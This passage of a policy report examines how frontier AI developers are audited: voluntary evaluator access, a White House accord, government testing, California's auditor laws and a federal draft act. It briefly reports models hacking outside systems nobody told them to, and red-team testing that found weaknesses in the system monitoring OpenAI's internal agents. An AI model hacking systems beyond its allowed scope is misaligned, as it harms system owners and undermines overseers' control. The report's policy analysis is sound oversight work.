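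Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that the company admitted them voluntarily. He still concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because evaluators get selected resources for a set assessment rather than the access an employee has. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, so later ones may go further.

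### The White House accord

OpenAI described its agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack systems nobody told them to
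- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The fourth layer fills a gap in the evaluators' agreements by making someone responsible for acting on a bad finding, but that responsibility stays within the company, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text is about a page long, so the companies still have to decide what an auditor may see, how independent the auditor must be and what the auditor may publish. One company could meet the pledge by giving an auditor four months inside, as Apollo had, and another by having a consultant read its written policies.

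Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Until then, the pledge might have a little legal force in one situation. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could try to treat that as deception, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises.

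### Testing by the government

The federal government also tests models by agreement. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed officials to write a framework for reviewing frontier models, under which companies could submit a model up to 30 days before release. The order stated that the framework was not a mandatory licence. In August the White House said it would not publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

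Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them, and a published test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. But the White House planned to show the framework to the developers and hide it from everyone else, which is the opposite of what the first concern calls for. Independent researchers cannot judge whether the tests are good, and the public cannot tell what a company means if it says its model went through government review.

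Government testing is voluntary on paper, but officials have shown that they can act on alarming findings, which METR and Apollo cannot do. In June, officials effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before the company made them available. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 the next month, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. Any company deciding whether to volunteer would remember what had happened to Anthropic.

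### Does voluntary access go further than any law could?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its speed. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators access 16 days after the attack ended, and they published 44 days after it. A vetted researcher under Europe's Digital Services Act may wait 80 working days just for a regulator's decision, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. Voluntary access has also gone deeper than American disclosure laws require, since none of them entitles an outsider to read an agent's raw reasoning or work at a company for eleven weeks.

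Cooperation also makes it easier to specify data that researchers have never seen, a problem for Europe's vetted researchers. The Hugging Face team could ask OpenAI's researchers how they had assembled the data, notice what was missing and request more. OpenAI also raised the limits on how fast the team could run its analysis. Under a legal demand, a company that wanted to be obstructive could provide only what the order listed, without explaining it.

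Voluntary access goes further than current law in some respects, but that doesn't mean it goes further than any law could. Amodei himself drew a comparison with government supervisors in banks, and California's ASSURE Act would bring in embedded evaluators by law. The European Commission can already test a model directly, whereas the Hugging Face investigators could not query the main one. Both companies also kept evaluators from examining some questions, such as whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate and how Anthropic divided its computing power. A legislature could make those questions a priority for auditors.

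The access may also not have been fully voluntary. Companies made the pledges after a summer in which several companies' models had hacked outside systems, and while lawmakers were drafting stronger rules. A company may grant access partly to show that it does not need a law. If so, some of the access could end once a law no longer seems likely.

### Is access that a company can withdraw a form of accountability?

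Losing access is a threat to an evaluator whose work depends on it. METR acknowledged in its work with OpenAI that concern about future access had influenced some of its decisions, and noted in its work with Anthropic that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. A company can benefit from this concern without revoking access. It can let a four-month pilot end and choose a less critical evaluator for the next one, as X did when it replaced its critical auditor under European law.

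When the arrangement is public, people can at least see when a company withdraws access. If OpenAI ended Apollo's work after two months, journalists would ask why, and they would report it if Apollo stayed silent. Anthropic's treatment of METR since May also suggests that a company may value a critic, because praise from an evaluator that never complains is worth little. But these incentives work best on a company that wants a reputation for safety, and they don't give outsiders access to a developer that doesn't care about having one.

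Even with secure access, someone has to act on what the evaluator finds. In another exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. The company probably made the repairs, since it had good reason to, but a regulator could have required proof.

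## Who would carry out mandated audits, and who would check them?

The best-documented outside work at frontier developers has come from small nonprofit teams such as METR's. Once the annual audits in Illinois begin in 2028, many more people will have to do this work, and someone will have to check whether they do it well.

### The supply of auditors

Accountancy firms have the most staff and the longest experience of obtaining records from companies. Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024) reported that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC saw a business opportunity in applying their methods to AI. Three of the four already carry out most platform audits in Europe, but they do not vouch for the algorithms.

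Security and technology firms also want the work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors and says the White House accord has a giant loophole. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them, but the question is fair because the accord doesn't define a qualified auditor. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt.

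Specialist nonprofits such as METR, Apollo and Transluce know the most about frontier models, but they are small. Academics are cheaper and usually more independent. However, independent auditors typically have access only to the public query interface, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

There is no good count of people who could do a frontier audit. The British government's 2024 survey of the market found 524 firms, 84 of them specialists, selling AI assurance in the UK and employing about 12,600 people. Those figures include consultants and sellers of monitoring software. They don't show how many people could judge a test of how accurately a model answers questions about biological weapons.

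Most people with that skill work for the companies that need auditing. An August article in Fortune (2026) argued that a federal audit mandate would draw some of them away from those companies by creating a market for their work. Business groups in California had cited the same shortage as an argument against regulation, calling the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Both arguments could be right. A mandate can create demand quickly, but Illinois allows only about a year and a half between enactment and the first audits, which is little time to train someone who has never worked on a frontier model.

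### The charge that evaluators are too close to the companies

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too closely tied to the leading developers. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems.

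Some outside investigators have personal ties to AI companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

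The two complaints imply opposite mistakes, since an evaluator who fears catastrophe has a reason to exaggerate what she finds, while one with friends at the company has a reason to play it down. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was partly reassuring and partly critical, which fits neither mistake, though one review is weak evidence. Evaluators have ties to the companies because the field is small, but those ties still give them a reason to be lenient.

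A shared outlook may do more harm by narrowing what evaluators study. Evaluators who worry mostly about catastrophe will look for signs of it, and perhaps nobody will look at biased loan decisions or chatbots that harm teenagers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Bringing in evaluators with other interests would help more than excluding everyone with a particular philosophy, which would not solve the problem and would leave even fewer experts.

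Brundage and colleagues would also require a cooling-off period for people who move from industry to auditing or back. But if most experts work at developers, a two-year wait would keep new recruits away from the audits they understand best. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models instead. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to invent them and to copy what they saw.

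### California's registry of auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors whose expertise the state has checked. By July, lawmakers had put audit duties into at least seven bills, and none had become law with the duty intact. Judging by the business groups' letter, one reason may be that nobody had settled who could do the audits or what would happen to a bad auditor.

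From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would presumably count. A journalist who queries a chatbot would not have to register, because she doesn't examine internal controls.

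Auditors can register with little proof of skill. The law doesn't require an exam or an inspection of their past work. They list their certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words, and submit a procedure that names the standards they use and explains why their methods are reliable. The state publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditors.

AB 1405 does set rules of conduct:

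- An auditor may not audit a system she helped to design or run.
- She may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this ban, so an auditor can write a lenient report and immediately ask the company for a job.

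The law gives the auditor no right of access. Her report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access she had, but she doesn't have to give it to anyone except the company. The bank's consultant from the earlier examples would have to write that she saw only a test account, but the bank could keep the report private and announce that a registered auditor had examined its model.

California's law treats licensed accountants as meeting its reporting and independence rules if they cover the required subjects and follow their own profession's standards, including those for attestation. PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy programme were attestations. The profession's independence rules are more detailed than California's, so it is reasonable to let accountants follow them instead, but they don't ensure that an accountant understands how a language model works.

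### California's verification organisations

SB 813 has more requirements. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants have to submit their qualifications and proposed tests. The agency must consider their technical staff, their independence and how they identify risks. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over false statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

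The law doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations, and it doesn't give the organisations access to developers that do hire them. They may charge developers market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

The July version of the bill would have set up a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with state law and another for safety well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and doesn't require the state to define a safe AI system. Instead, the agency sets criteria for auditors and consults working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

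OpenAI and Anthropic backed both laws, according to MLex (2026), while the software trade group BSA said California was moving before national and international standards were ready. MLex also reports that Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes to study audits and independent verification. Studying audits does not give auditors access to companies, but a pilot could show what access auditors ask for and how often companies refuse.

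### The federal draft

The Great American AI Act would give auditors much stronger rights. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. They later turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have a centre in the Commerce Department license the verification organisations. Every developer with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one within a year of enactment and be audited twice a year after that. The developer would have to provide, on request, "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else reasonably necessary. That wording includes staff and probably covers the working model,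 which settles two points that Illinois leaves open.

Refusing access would be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day of refusal would count as a new violation. A developer that refused for 90 days could owe $90 million. The developer could still impose security rules, but only narrow ones, and the auditor would have to report any material limit on what she saw.

| | What officials check about the auditor | Must developers hire one? | What the auditor may see |
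|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Registration details, and conduct after a complaint | No | Whatever the company agrees to |
| SB 813 | Expertise, methods and independence | No | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Great American AI Act draft | The same, and whether the methods are good enough to keep risk acceptable | Yes, twice a year | Unredacted records, staff and systems |

The public would see little of the audit reports, because they would go to the centre and the draft exempts them from the federal freedom of information law. The audit section would expire three years after enactment, so each developer might go through only four or five audits.

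The draft also requires an organisation to prove its independence from the AI industry before it gets a licence. But the developer would choose and pay the organisation, and there are few large developers. An organisation that does only frontier audits would get nearly all its income from that industry.

### What an auditor can measure against

An auditor needs a standard to judge a company against. Suppose two auditors examine the bank's loan model and both find that its approval rate is 4 percentage points lower for applicants from the poorer district. If one counts a 3-point gap as bias and the other allows 5 points, they will reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. Neither has made a mistake, but the bank has a reason to hire the more lenient auditor next year.

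Existing international standards mostly cover how a company manages AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, a company must set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the skills their auditors need. A certificate can therefore show that a competent firm found the right procedures in place, but not that a particular model is safe. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, yet METR found in 2026 that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not support an important conclusion.

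The UK is trying to build up the profession first. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) identified poor quality, a shortage of skills and a lack of access to information as obstacles. The government planned to bring experts together to write a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information auditors need, as steps towards certifying individual professionals. These steps are voluntary, so a company can still refuse to give auditors that information.

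Standards for the models themselves are harder to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

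The federal draft would have required auditors to judge a model's safety by deciding whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer estimates that its model will save 5,000 lives by speeding up medical research, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance it will help someone cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the model passes. If the auditor thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10,000 lives and the model fails. No test available today can distinguish between those two probabilities. The auditor would be giving an opinion, perhaps a well-informed one, and a developer that disliked it could look for an auditor with a different opinion.

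The lack of auditing standards is a stronger reason to start with narrower questions than to wait, because auditors who see real systems are among the people best placed to write those standards.

### Saying how much an audit is worth

Readers also need to know how hard an auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which work as a label for the confidence an audit deserves:

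- **Level 1** is the best of what auditors do now. They rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements. The auditor looks at the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety.
- **Level 3** takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and risks.
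- **Level 4** is strict enough to rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors should get more access at higher levels. That access can include the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

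The levels would make some current claims easier to compare. METR had much of the access that level 2 calls for at Anthropic, but its first study there covered only one question. An Illinois audit will look at the whole company, as level 2 requires, but may not examine the model at all. Companies audited in either way could say that an independent expert had audited them, but if they had to label the audit with its level, they would also have to disclose how thorough it was.

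Labels can also mislead, because auditors will have a reason to award level 2 generously if customers and insurers start to ask for it. Someone therefore has to check the labels too. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once the facts behind them change, for example when the developer alters the model. That would stop a company from advertising an audit of a system it no longer sells.

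The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work under the plan. According to the paper, though, being listed as a co-author doesn't mean endorsing all of it.

### Who would check the auditors

California will mostly wait for complaints before investigating auditors. After a complaint, the agency may investigate a registered auditor and, if the auditor has had a chance to fix the problem, remove them from the registry. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. But a company has no reason to complain about a lenient audit, and outsiders normally won't have seen the report. The people most likely to complain are the auditor's own employees. AB 1405 protects them if they report the auditor for breaking its rules, but not if they report a danger they saw at the developer.

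The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered all of that, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could easily afford this, but the fee could keep out university teams and small nonprofits, and so reduce the supply of trustworthy auditors that the registry is meant to increase.

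The federal draft has stronger checks. The centre could demand an auditor's full report and supporting materials, and order another audit to check the findings. It would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved proved not to be acceptably safe. But a regulator with only three or four licensed organisations would hesitate to close one.

The draft, however, protects a licensed auditing organisation from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small evaluators would take the work, since a single judgment could bankrupt them. But the draft would protect careless auditors as much as careful ones. A duty to show reasonable care, like the one financial auditors have, would give AI auditors more reason to look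 closely, and a cap on damages could keep small firms in the market.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accountants' work. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

### Private auditors or public ones

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, makes the usual case for private verification in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*: governments cannot keep pace with the technology, and companies cannot be trusted to grade themselves. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed a fuller version of the idea, called "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, whom developers must pay for oversight. Competition should push those regulators to find better and cheaper methods.

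Auditors could also compete by being lenient. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, so it has a reason to demand access and to charge more if the developer refuses. This could work well for frequent, moderate harms, such as data leaks, because insurers can learn from past claims. It would work less well for a catastrophe that has never happened and could cost more than the insurer can pay.

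Another solution is to keep private auditors but change who pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic has suggested government money or a common fund, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors from a pool, although it also changed other things.

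Certification under SB 813 is voluntary, but it could still matter in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A developer might therefore pay for an audit mainly to show a jury that it was careful. Whether that helps the public depends on how demanding the audit was, and the developer can pick the auditor.

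Governments have some of the staff they would need to audit AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, employs researchers who test frontier models, and the European Commission can appoint experts when its own staff are not enough. No state is likely to employ enough people to fully audit every large developer, but checking the work of other auditors takes far fewer people. A state office with a dozen capable engineers could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests each year, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, if the law let them see the same records and run the same models.
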